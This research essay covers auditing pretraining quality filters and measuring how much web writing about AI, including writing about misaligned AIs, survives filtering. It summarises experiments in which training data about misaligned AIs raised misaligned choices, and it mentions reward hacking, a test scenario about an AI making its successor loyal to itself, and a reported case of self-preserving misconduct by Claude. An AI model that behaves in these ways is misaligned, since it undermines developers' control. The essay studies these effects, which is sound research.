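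DCLM's classifier averages over the words of the whole page, while FineWeb-Edu's scores only the opening of a long page, so the page's two percentiles may be based on different text. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) works around this limit by scoring a text in chunks and averaging the results. The average reflects more of the page but doesn't reproduce FineWeb-Edu's decisions. If the first chunk of an essay scored 3.2 and three later chunks scored 1.6 each, the average would be 2.0, below the cutoff, but FineWeb-Edu would keep the essay because it would use only the first score.

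A single educational score also combines qualities that can vary separately. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) note that a page can be engaging but inaccurate, or accurate but badly organised. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of excerpts from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu on six criteria, including factual accuracy, engagement and suitability for primary school. They then trained smaller models to score single texts on each criterion, and the best model matched 91.7% of held-out comparisons on average. Separate scores could show whether the AI explainers that pass a filter are accurate as well as educational.

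Nothing in the six criteria or FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt concerns a document's stance on its topic. Two clear introductions to AI could both score 3 even if one predicts that AI systems will deceive their users and the other predicts that they will be reliable. Two corpora can therefore have similar score distributions for writing about AI but differ in their attitudes towards it.

A quality filter can change the balance of attitudes in a corpus without scoring stance, if stance correlates with style. Suppose half of the text about AI in a pool is warnings on personal blogs, of which 5% passes the filter, and the other half is reassuring reference articles, of which 20% passes. Warnings would fall from 50% of the AI text to 20%. To detect this, an auditor would have to label each page's stance and plot the two groups' quality scores side by side.

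## Passing genre-labelled samples through the filters

An auditor can also run each filter on pages whose genre is already known and compare the pass rates. Calculating category shares, by contrast, requires a classifier to find the stories in a whole pool. A few hundred pages per genre are enough to be useful, and a person can read them all to check the labels. The genre can also be narrower than any WebOrganizer format, such as stories narrated by a robot.

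### Pass rates for three genres

Suppose an auditor collects 500 short stories, 500 forum threads and 500 research abstracts, and runs both filters on them at their published cutoffs. If *x* of *n* pages pass, the observed pass rate is *p* = *x*/*n*, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

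The counts in this table are invented.

| Genre (500 pages each) | Pass FineWeb-Edu | 95% interval | Pass DCLM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 20 (4%) | 2.6% to 6.1% | 60 (12%) | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| Forum threads | 15 (3%) | 1.8% to 4.9% | 90 (18%) | 14.9% to 21.6% |
| Research abstracts | 210 (42%) | 37.8% to 46.4% | 80 (16%) | 13.0% to 19.5% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter passes abstracts about ten times as often as stories, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The one-point gap between stories and threads could easily be chance, since the interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points.

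Both filters score the same stories, which makes their comparison more precise. If 10 stories pass both filters, then 50 pass only DCLM's and 10 pass only FineWeb-Edu's, so the filters disagree on only 60 stories. DCLM's pass rate is 8 points higher, with an interval of about 5 to 11 points.

Whether the genre's share grows also depends on the overall pass rate. DCLM's filter keeps 10% of its pool, so the amplification ratio for stories would be 1.2, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.5. Because the interval includes 1, the auditor could be confident that DCLM's filter passes more stories than FineWeb-Edu's and still not know whether it raises or lowers their share. FineWeb-Edu's filter gave 7.5% of Hugging Face's held-out pages a score of 3 or more, so its ratio would be 0.53, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.81, and the share of stories would fall.

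Even an exact ratio wouldn't give the share of pages that are stories. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that stories went from 1% of the pages to 1.2%, or from 3% to 3.6%. The sample contains 500 stories however many the pool has, so the starting share has to come from another source, such as a pool labelled with WebOrganizer.

### AboutMe, a precedent from 2024

In January 2024, before either classifier was released, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues published a much larger audit, *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl snapshots dated 2020 to 2023. They used the "about" page to work out who ran each site and what it covered, then ran ten filters on another page drawn at random from the same site. The method built on a 2022 study in which Gururangan and other colleagues found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured high-school newspapers from wealthier,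 more educated and urban areas.

Four of the ten filters detect English and six judge quality. Four of the quality filters are classifiers that recognise text similar to a reference collection. The other two are the MassiveText rules and a score for how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. To compare the classifiers, Lucy and colleagues looked at which of 50 topics appeared most often in the tenth of pages that each classifier scored highest and the tenth it scored lowest. A topic that a classifier neither favoured nor disfavoured would have 10% of its pages in each group.

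| Reference collection | Topics most often in the top tenth | Topics most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | News and media (27%), film (24%), writing and books (24%) | Homes (21%), property (18%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%), writing and books (20%), software (20%) | Property (20%), homes (18%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media (28%), clubs (23%), music (23%) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewellery (20%) |
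| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%), film (25%), music (21%) | Cleaning services (22%), homes (20%) |

News sites passed three of these classifiers at about three times the average rate, but in the single-pool experiment by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both reduced the share of news. This is probably because Reddit users and Wikipedia editors link to a lot of news, while the newer classifiers learned from ratings of educational value and from instruction data. The pass rates in AboutMe describe older classifiers, so an auditor shouldn't apply them to current corpora. The broader finding, that a quality classifier favours the subjects of its reference text, has held up better.

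The results for MassiveText's rules are still relevant because FineWeb and DCLM both use them to clean their pools. The rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% from a cluster of personal blogs. They also removed a slightly smaller share of pages by individuals (25.9%) than by organisations (28.3%), although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to lose less because they can afford editors.

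The text a filter keeps depends on more than its reference collection. Two of the filters were trained on Wikipedia, one as a classifier and the other as a language model, but the correlation between their rankings of the 50 topics was only 0.38.

The topic labels describe sites rather than pages. A novelist's site counts under writing and books even if the sampled page is a list of tour dates, so the 24% in the table isn't a pass rate for fiction. Lucy and colleagues also had to use a reconstruction of GPT-3's classifier. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, also used a reconstruction, in its case of the quality filter for Google's PaLM model. The books used to train the original filter were no longer available, so the researchers substituted books from Project Gutenberg, which are mostly old. A filter rebuilt this way might treat modern fiction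 differently from the original. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers are public, so an auditor can run them directly.

### Register labels in the HPLT corpora

HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual corpora from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, is one source of labelled pages. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues labelled the pages of the project's second release by register, linguists' term for a type of text defined by its situation and purpose. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also includes register labels.

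The scheme has 25 classes, of which nine are main registers and 16 are subregisters. The table's last column gives the percentage of HPLT's English pages labelled with only that main register. Another 23.6% have several labels and 2.5% have none.

| Main register | Subregisters | English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article; research article; description of a thing or person; FAQ; legal terms | 27.1% |
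| Narrative | News report; sports report; narrative blog | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell; news and opinion blog or editorial | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | None | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Review; opinion blog; religious blog or sermon; advice | 5.4% |
| Machine-translated | None | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | None | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interview | 0.2% |

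Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) note in *Register Always Matters* that categories such as opinionated, informational and lyrical text are usually called "registers" in linguistics and "genres" in language technology. The categories overlap with WebOrganizer's formats. For example, Research article is close to Academic Writing, and Interactive discussion covers much of Comment Section and Q&A Forum.

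None of the register scheme's 25 classes is for fiction, so a short story would presumably get the general Narrative label, which also covers news and diary-style blogs. Poems and song lyrics have their own register, but WebOrganizer puts them in the same format as stories. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, point out that a simpler scheme, X-GENRE, counts all Narrative pages without a subregister as "Prose/Lyrical", although the language of these pages is closer to informational description. An auditor who converted register labels to X-GENRE to find stories would therefore collect many pages that aren't fiction.

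### Several labels for one page

The register classifier learned from human labels, whereas WebOrganizer's classifiers learned from labels produced by a language model. Henriksson and colleagues trained the register classifier on web pages in five languages, mostly from the English corpus CORE. CORE's developers found 47,853 pages by searching Google for common three-word phrases, and had four online workers classify each page. At least two workers had to agree on a label, and three or more agreed on 69% of the pages.

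The classifier gives each register its own probability, and these don't have to add up to 1. HPLT's English statistics count a label if its probability is at least 0.4. Suppose a page contains a short story followed by a thread in which readers argue about the ending, and the classifier gives it 0.7 for Narrative and 0.45 for Interactive discussion. The page gets both labels, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would get only Narrative. WebOrganizer assigns each page only one format, so an audit of forum arguments would miss this page if it were labelled Creative Writing.

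In practice, the register labels may also miss the comment thread. Burchell and colleagues set their text extractor to leave out comments, so the classifier may never receive the readers' argument. The classifier also processes only the first 512 tokens, which a story of ordinary length would fill. Multiple labels are more useful when a page mixes registers from the start, as in a blog post that alternates between narrative and argument.

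The classifier's F1 score on English test pages is 72%. This can't be compared with the roughly 92% agreement for WebOrganizer's format classifier, because WebOrganizer's test left out unclear pages, while Henriksson and colleagues tested on all pages, against human labels. When they left out the pages with the least certain labels, 24% of the total across the five languages, the English score rose to 84%. On the uncertain pages alone, it was 39%. They conclude that ambiguity in web text limits performance more than the model does. But they identified the uncertain pages by finding where the labels differed strongly from a similar model's predictions, so part of the improvement was guaranteed.

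Label errors can distort the measured pass rate when an auditor draws a sample by register. If the classifier's precision and recall were equal, people would disagree with 28% of its English labels. Suppose 28% of the pages in a sample of research articles were mislabelled, and FineWeb-Edu's filter passed 8% of those and 42% of the real articles. The measured pass rate would be about 32%, which is 10 points too low and more than twice the margin of error in the example with 500 abstracts. The auditor can avoid most of this error by reading the 500 pages and replacing the mislabelled ones.

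### Models trained on one register

Myntti and colleagues also used the HPLT labels to test how registers affect a model's abilities. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register or a mixture, and averaged each model's scores on nine standard benchmarks. They used HPLT text from before its final cleaning, since cleaning rules might remove some registers more than others.

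No main register did as well on its own as a random sample of the whole corpus. How-to text and Opinion did best. Lyrical, Machine-translated and Informational persuasion did worst, and News was also near the bottom. But pages labelled as both How-to and Informational description beat the random sample, so hybrid pages can be more useful for training than pages from either register alone.

Mixtures did better still. An equal mix of those hybrid pages, How-to, descriptions of things or people, and Opinion scored higher on average than FineWeb. Adding Narrative lowered the average slightly, and then adding Interactive discussion lowered it more. The researchers note that discussion text might harm performance on these tests, or might just displace other text. Adding it as a sixth ingredient cut each of the other five from a fifth of the mix to a sixth.

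Such results could lead a developer to drop forum threads, but DCLM's filter increases the share of Comment Section text and still improves benchmark scores. Training on the threads it keeps probably raises those scores much more than training on a random sample of discussion pages would.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. The Narrative model did well on questions about social situations but scored barely above chance on the harder science questions. The Opinion model did well on questions about social situations and everyday knowledge. The Narrative text is largely news and blogs, so even the Narrative results are a poor guide to the effect of training on fiction.

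### Labelling many properties at once

Newer tools label more than genre. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes three small language models, released in February 2026, that label each document with 18 properties, including writing quality, depth of reasoning, commercial bias and intended audience. One property, content type, has 18 possible values, and a document can have several of them.

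The value "creative" covers stories and poems, but its examples also include film reviews and game content. "Conversational" covers forum threads, comment chains, and logs of people talking to AI assistants. An auditor studying how models learn to behave as assistants would want to separate the assistant logs from the forum threads. Unlike the register classifier, the models can process documents of up to 64,000 tokens, so they could label both a long story and the thread below it if the text extractor had kept the thread.

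Idahl and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 documents by comparing their labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from Google. The largest propella-1 model, with 4 billion parameters, had an overall agreement score of 0.779, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored 0.729. The overall score is a weighted average over 17 properties:

(11/17) × mean weighted kappa + (1/17) × F1 + (5/17) × mean overlap

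Weighted kappa applies to the 11 properties with ordered values, such as quality, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. F1 applies to the one yes-or-no property, whether the document contains personal information. Overlap is the number of values both models chose divided by the number that either chose, and applies to the five properties that can have several values at once, including content type. If one model labels a page "creative" and the other labels it "creative" and "conversational", the overlap is 0.5.

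The score of 0.779 is an average across 17 properties, only one of which is content type, so it doesn't show how often the model gets the genre right. Performance on content type could be much better or worse than the average. The test also didn't include human labels, and the researchers acknowledge that mistakes shared between language models could inflate the agreement.

An audit benefits most from being able to compare pages that are alike in other ways. If DCLM's filter passes more forum threads than stories, an auditor could check whether the gap remains among equally well-written pages. Idahl and colleagues ran a simpler audit on Nemotron-CC, labelling 10,000 documents from each of its five quality levels. Even the top level contained some documents that were heavily commercial or had little information.

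The released labels cover about three billion documents, but none from FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-baseline. An auditor would have to label those corpora separately. The largest model can process a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, so 100,000 documents would take about an hour.

### Which sites and years a sample represents

A sample of known genre often comes from a few convenient sites, which can distort the result. DCLM's filter, for example, seems to keep most text from Reddit but much less from other discussion sites. An auditor who took all 500 threads in a forum sample from Reddit would conclude that DCLM's filter keeps most forum discussion. The confidence interval would be narrow, but it would apply only to Reddit.

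Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem when they assembled a new set of labelled pages in *Babbar26 main × genre*. Their 1,111 pages come from 1,006 domains, and the ten most common domains together supply only 34. They also kept the original HTML, so an auditor can extract the text with the tools that FineWeb and DCLM use. Many older collections contain only plain text, which rules this out. The choice of extractor matters because the main content averages about 11,800 characters, out of 59,000 for the full page.

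However, Babbar26's five genres are too broad for an audit of alignment-relevant content. They describe layout, and "article" means any page built around a continuous block of text, which could be a story, an essay or a research paper. Broad classes do make labelling more reliable. Two sets of labels for Babbar26 agreed on 84.5% of pages at first, and on 97.1% after the researchers clarified the rules and went through the pages again. For CORE, agreement was 0.66 for its eight main registers and 0.53 for 56 finer ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

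Another limit is the age of the labelled pages. CORE dates from 2015, so its discussion pages can't include arguments about ChatGPT. Web pages have also changed in form. The median page in Babbar26 has almost twice as much readable text as the median page in KI-04, a genre collection from 2004.

To measure pass rates that apply to FineWeb-Edu, an auditor could draw pages from several FineWeb snapshots and many sites, then label them by hand. Pages taken straight from the web would include some that FineWeb's cleaning rules remove before the quality filter runs. The auditor should also report the pass rate separately for each year and for the largest sites. If 70% of Reddit threads passed a filter and 10% of threads from other forums did, the average would depend mostly on the share of Reddit threads in the sample.

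## Finding writing about AI, which no category names

An auditor can't find writing about AI by looking up a WebOrganizer category, because none of the 24 topics or 24 formats is for AI. Wettig and colleagues define Science & Technology as covering the sciences, mathematics and engineering, Software as covering the use of programs and the internet, and Software Development as covering coding and algorithms. A page about AI could belong to any of these topics, but many belong to none of them. The table shows where five documents fall under the rules.

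| Document | Topic | Format | What could change the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story in which a cargo ship's computer locks out the crew | Transportation or Science & Technology | Creative Writing | A long comment thread below it: Comment Section |
| Plot summary of *The Terminator* on Wikipedia | Entertainment | Knowledge Article | On a fan's own site: Personal Blog |
| Research paper on reward hacking | Science & Technology or Software Development | Academic Writing | Rewritten for a company's blog: News (Org.) |
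| Forum thread on whether AI will wipe out humanity | Science & Technology, Politics or Literature | Comment Section | On a question-and-answer site: Q&A Forum |
| News report on a bill to regulate AI | Politics | News Article | Rewritten as an editorial: Nonfiction Writing |

(Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Literature is a possible topic for the thread because it includes philosophy.)

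The five documents have five different formats and at least three topics. In the single-pool experiment, DCLM's filter raised the shares of four of these formats and more than halved News Article, while FineWeb-Edu's raised only Academic Writing and Knowledge Article. No single category can therefore represent writing about AI. Even Science & Technology, the most obvious choice, is mostly about other things and leaves out the film summary and the report on the bill.

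Finer subject categories help only partly. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives each page a subject number of up to three digits from a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey Decimal system used in libraries, in which 5 is science, 51 mathematics and 512 algebra. Dewey's number for artificial intelligence is 006.3, which has one more digit than Essential-Web records, and libraries shelve novels as literature whatever they are about. Essential-Web allows a second subject label, so a story about a ship's computer might be labelled fiction first and computing second. Searching for that combination would leave fewer pages to check, but it would also return stories about computers that don't involve AI.

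### Separating a change in categories from a change within them

Category shares are still useful if the auditor also knows what fraction of each category is about AI. Let *w* be a category's share of the pool and *w*′ its share of the filtered corpus, and let *r* and *r*′ be the fractions of the category's tokens that are about AI before and after filtering. AI writing's share of the pool is the sum of *wr* over all categories, and filtering changes it by

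Σ (*w*′ − *w*) *r* + Σ *w*′ (*r*′ − *r*)

The first sum is the change expected from the new mix of categories if the filter had picked pages at random within each category. The second is the change due to which pages it picked within each category.

For example, DCLM's filter raised Creative Writing from 1.9% to 5.4% of tokens in the single-pool experiment. The 0.5% rate for stories about AI is an assumption.

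| | Creative Writing's share of the corpus | AI stories' share of Creative Writing | AI stories' share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.0095% |
| After filtering, if the rate stays the same | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.027% |
| After filtering, if the rate halves | 5.4% | 0.25% | 0.0135% |

If the rate halves, the first sum is a gain of 0.0175 percentage points and the second is a loss of 0.0135, for a net gain of 0.004. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, AI stories would grow from 47.5 million to 67.5 million tokens, half of the 135 million expected from the category shares alone. If the rate fell below about 0.18%, the model would get fewer AI stories than before, even though fiction as a whole had nearly tripled.

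The filter could have kept all of the AI stories or none, and the category shares can't show how many it kept, so the stories' share of the filtered corpus could be anything from zero to 0.063% (their 0.0095% share before filtering, divided by the overall pass rate of 15%).

A loss in one category can also cancel a gain in another. If 0.5% of news reports were about AI too, the fall in News Article from 9.0% to 3.9% would remove 0.0255 percentage points, more than the growth of fiction adds. An auditor who examined only fiction would get the direction of the total change wrong.

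An auditor could use the matched mixtures that Wettig and colleagues built to measure the effect of selection within categories directly. Their random pages match DCLM's mix of topics and formats, but DCLM's filter didn't choose them. The effect would be the difference between an AI detector's results on these pages and on DCLM's own selection.

The taxonomy determines how much of a change counts as "within categories". A filter that replaced war stories with robot stories would change the rate of writing about AI within Creative Writing. If robot stories had their own category, the same replacement would count as a change in category shares.

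### A keyword detector built for recall

Measuring the rates requires a detector for writing about AI. Tice and colleagues built one, a blocklist of 685 terms in nine groups, to filter such writing out of DCLM text before training models on the remaining text.

| Group | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag a document on their own** | | |
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research |
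| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer |
| **Flag a document only in combination** | | |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction |

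A term from any of the first four groups is enough to flag a document. Otherwise, the document must contain both a term for an intelligent entity and a term from one of the last four groups. The rules apply to the full text and ignore capitalization, and the two terms don't have to be near each other.

These rules would flag some pages by mistake. A repair guide that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner and a dangerous battery would meet the two-term rule, as would a recruitment page that mentions AI and career goals. "Transformer" can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, and "LLM" can mean a law degree.

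The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the tokens in the pretraining data, leaving 453.5 billion of the original 500 billion. It also flagged 7.88% of the higher-quality text used in a later stage. Most of the flagged documents mentioned an intelligent entity together with a negative term.

To tune the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed an AI or some other non-human intelligence in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. They accepted lower precision to do this, and they describe the rules as probably unsuitable for production use. That was reasonable for their experiment, because missing a relevant document would have weakened the test more than removing some documents unnecessarily.

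For an audit, 9.30% is therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate. If documents about AI made up 2% of the tokens, at least three quarters of the flagged text would be about something else. The researchers also tuned the list on the same 230 documents they used to measure recall, so full recall on them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the labelled set came from DCLM pages with science-fiction terms, a collection of AI safety literature, and LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk. A story whose machine is only called "the Caretaker" would be unlikely to appear in such a set, and the rules could easily miss it.

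Flagging whole documents also inflates the count when AI is only a passing subject. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how newspapers and Twitter users discuss AI, avoids this in its newspaper sample by analysing only the text within two sentences of a search term, which produced extracts averaging 84 words. A 2,000-word news round-up containing one extract of that length would add 84 words to the total under this method and 2,000 under the blocklist. Counting only the extracts is better for estimating how much text about AI a model is trained on, but it would leave out most of a story in which the author names the machine once and then calls it "she".

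Tice and colleagues suggest two ways to make a detector more precise, both from projects that removed dangerous knowledge from training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a keyword screen for text about biological threats that lets through around 90% of documents and sends any with two or more blocked terms to a trained classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier used to find harmful information about weapons of mass destruction. An auditor could build either kind of detector for writing about AI, but would need labelled examples, including many ordinary pages about robot vacuum cleaners.

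### Training with and without writing about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied the material about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 questions that cast it as an AI and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

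They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and generated synthetic training documents about AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with the blocklist | 31% | 22% |
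| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus documents about aligned AIs | 4% | 4% |

Adding positive documents to unfiltered text, which still contained all the web's usual writing about dangerous AIs, lowered the rate from 45% to 9%. Filtering the text as well lowered it only a little further. O'Brien, one of the researchers, has since described the improvement from filtering as modest, and said the team didn't make filtering a central recommendation because adding positive documents worked so much better.

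The filtering result suggests that the flagged text affects behaviour, but it can't show which part of that text is responsible. The blocklist removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as hostile writing, and it also removed a lot of text unrelated to AI. The researchers then repeated remaining documents to keep the total at 500 billion tokens, and this repetition is a second difference between the two models.

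Guessing could also explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that picked answers at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, and the unfiltered model made it 45% of the time. The unfiltered model also showed the strongest tendency to favour an answer by its position. But if the filtered model never guessed, and the unfiltered model would have matched its 31% when not guessing, the unfiltered model would have had to guess on about three quarters of the questions to reach 45%.

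Each condition is a single training run of a small model. The reported error bars, of one or two percentage points, cover only variation from the wording and order of the questions, not variation between training runs. The questions are simple two-way choices, so they measure what a model expects an AI to choose rather than what it would do over a long task.

After post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the system prompt. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs even made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, 27% compared with 35%, when the prompt contained only instructions for answering. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. An auditor who finds that a filter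 doubles the amount of writing about misbehaving AIs therefore can't assume that the finished assistant will behave worse.

Timing matters as well as quantity. Spreading 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AIs throughout training raised the rate before post-training to 51%, but adding just 500 million at the end raised it to 74%. Two developers could train on corpora with the same share of AI writing and get different results because they used the text in a different order.

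Evidence on fiction is mixed. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These did much worse than the synthetic documents based on the test scenarios. This may be because novels devote most of their words to plot and scenery, or because the synthetic documents resembled the test. Researchers at Anthropic, however, report that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment, as did documents about the principles the company sets for its model, Claude. They give both as examples of training whose benefits extend to unfamiliar situations.

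According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers also believe that misconduct by Claude in a test came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a hypothesis about one model's behaviour. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make it more plausible, but they don't separate the effect of fiction about evil AIs from that of safety papers, news and everything else on the blocklist.

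### Searching a full-text index

A keyword scan has to go through the entire corpus again whenever the auditor adds a term, but a full-text index makes each new search fast. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that covers DCLM-baseline. It is based on a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "Skynet" are next to one another in this list, so finding the first and last is enough to count them. The researchers store the list in a compressed form that takes 44% as much space as the corpus. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds.

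Their public service is one of two that cover DCLM-baseline, and the two count differently. The older one, documented in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, matches whole tokens and can combine terms in a search. An auditor could use it to count the places where "robot" occurs within 100 tokens of "deceived". When a term in a combined search has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random subset of documents. According to the documentation, this estimate can be zero even for a pair of common words such as "birds" and "oil".

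infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes searches for exact strings of characters, with capitals treated as different from small letters. A search for "AI" would therefore also count "EMAIL" and "AIRPORT", and a search for "robot" would miss "Robot" at the start of a sentence. Both services count occurrences, so a novel that uses the word "android" 400 times adds 400 to the total, as much as 400 news stories that use it once.

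Neither service includes FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The closest substitute is the index described in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025). It covers much of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss language model, including 4.8 trillion tokens from the version of FineWeb-Edu with a cutoff of 2. The Apertus developers had already removed toxic text, copyrighted material and websites that opted out of AI crawling. The index doesn't include DCLM-baseline. Its searches ignore capitalization and accents, and can allow other words between the words of a phrase. Comparing its count for "Skynet" with infini-gram's would therefore mix the effects of the quality filters with differences in cleaning and matching rules.

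Altemir Mariñas and colleagues also show that word counts give little information about context. They searched for terms from lists of abusive words and chemical-weapons terms, and most of the frequent matches were general words with many harmless uses. "Killing" and "dying" were among the most common in several languages, and the chemicals with the highest counts included glycerine and nitric acid. Counting "robot" or "superintelligence" would have the same problem. An index is more useful for retrieving pages than for counting them, because a person or a language model can read a sample of the matches and judge what they are about.

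### Having a language model label a sample

An auditor could use a language model to check things that a list of words can't, such as whether an AI's conduct is a main subject of the page, whether the page is fiction, and whether the AI behaves well or badly. The auditor could base the categories on the labelled set of Tice and colleagues: unrelated to AI, neutral, about misaligned AI and about aligned AI. A fifth category for mixed cases would help with stories like *Terminator 2*, in which one machine hunts a boy and another protects him.

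Keyword rules handle this distinction badly because stories about good and bad AIs use much the same words. The sentence "The robot never deceives its patients" contains both an intelligent entity and a negative verb, so the blocklist would flag a story containing it, as it would a story in which the robot lies. Many of the researchers' own positive synthetic documents, which lowered misalignment to 9%, describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so the blocklist would probably have removed many of them too.

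Labelling a whole corpus with a large model would be expensive, so an auditor would label a random sample. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of text written by AI rather than about it, describes how to draw one from Common Crawl. Each snapshot has an index of all its pages, so the researchers know how likely each page is to enter the sample. They count only pages with at least 500 characters of clean text, which excludes 42% of the archive's 194.9 billion page captures. An auditor needs to apply a similar rule both before and after filtering, because empty pages in the unfiltered pool would make writing about AI seem rarer there.

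Rare subjects make plain random sampling wasteful. If 0.0135% of pages were stories about AI, an auditor would have to label about 7,400 pages to expect to find one. Known sampling probabilities allow a more efficient design, in which the auditor draws extra pages from those flagged by keywords and gives each of them less weight in the total. Suppose the keywords flag 10% of pages, and the auditor labels 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged ones. If 400 of the flagged pages and 4 of the unflagged ones are about AI, the estimated share is

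10% × (400 / 2,000) + 90% × (4 / 2,000) = 2.18%

The unflagged pages are worth labelling even though few are about AI, because only they show what the keywords miss. In this example, they account for about 8% of the AI writing, but that figure is based on four pages, so it is very uncertain.

The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it counts | AI writing without the expected words | Good and bad AI conduct |
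|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Documents | Misses it | Can't tell them apart |
| Full-text index | Usually occurrences of a phrase | Misses it | Can't tell them apart unless someone reads the matches |
| Keyword screen, then classifier | Documents | Misses it | Can tell them apart if trained to |
| Language model on a random sample | Documents, or tokens if weighted by length | Can find it | Can tell them apart, with some errors |

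The language model's advantage depends on how accurate its labels are, and judging an AI's conduct is harder than recognising a recipe or a press release. A safety paper may describe a model that deceives its testers and explain how to prevent such deception, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is writing about misaligned AI. The auditor would therefore need people to label some of the same pages, to see how often they agree with one another and to measure the error rates needed to correct the model's counts.

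### No count across the three corpora

No published count of writing about AI appears to cover FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline. The nearest figure is the 9.30% for DCLM text, which comes from a detector designed to flag too much and covers only filtered text. Without the same detector's result for DCLM's unfiltered pool, an auditor can't calculate an amplification ratio or tell whether the quality filter raised or lowered the share.

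An auditor could make this count with existing tools. They could run the same keyword rules on FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM's cleaned pool and DCLM-baseline, then have one language model label flagged and unflagged pages from each, using the same prompt. WebOrganizer labels for those pages would give the rate of writing about AI in each category before and after filtering, and therefore both sums in the formula. Because the corpora cover different years, the main comparison should use only pages crawled before 2023, and newer pages should be counted separately.

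## How large a shift an audit can detect

The share of pages a detector flags can differ from the share that belong to a category, because the detector flags some pages wrongly and misses others. An auditor who knows both error rates can estimate the true share. The precision of that estimate depends mostly on how rare the category is.

### Correcting a share for the detector's errors

A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the fraction of true cases that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the fraction of non-cases that it leaves alone. The observed share is therefore

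observed = Se × true + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives

true = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening for disease. Its denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. When *J* is 0, the correction fails because the observed share does not depend on the true share.

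To correct the Creative Writing shares from Wettig and colleagues' single-pool experiment, we can assume that the format classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, close to WebOrganizer's reported accuracy on its worst format, and a specificity of 99.5%.

| Text | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1.9% | 1.8% |
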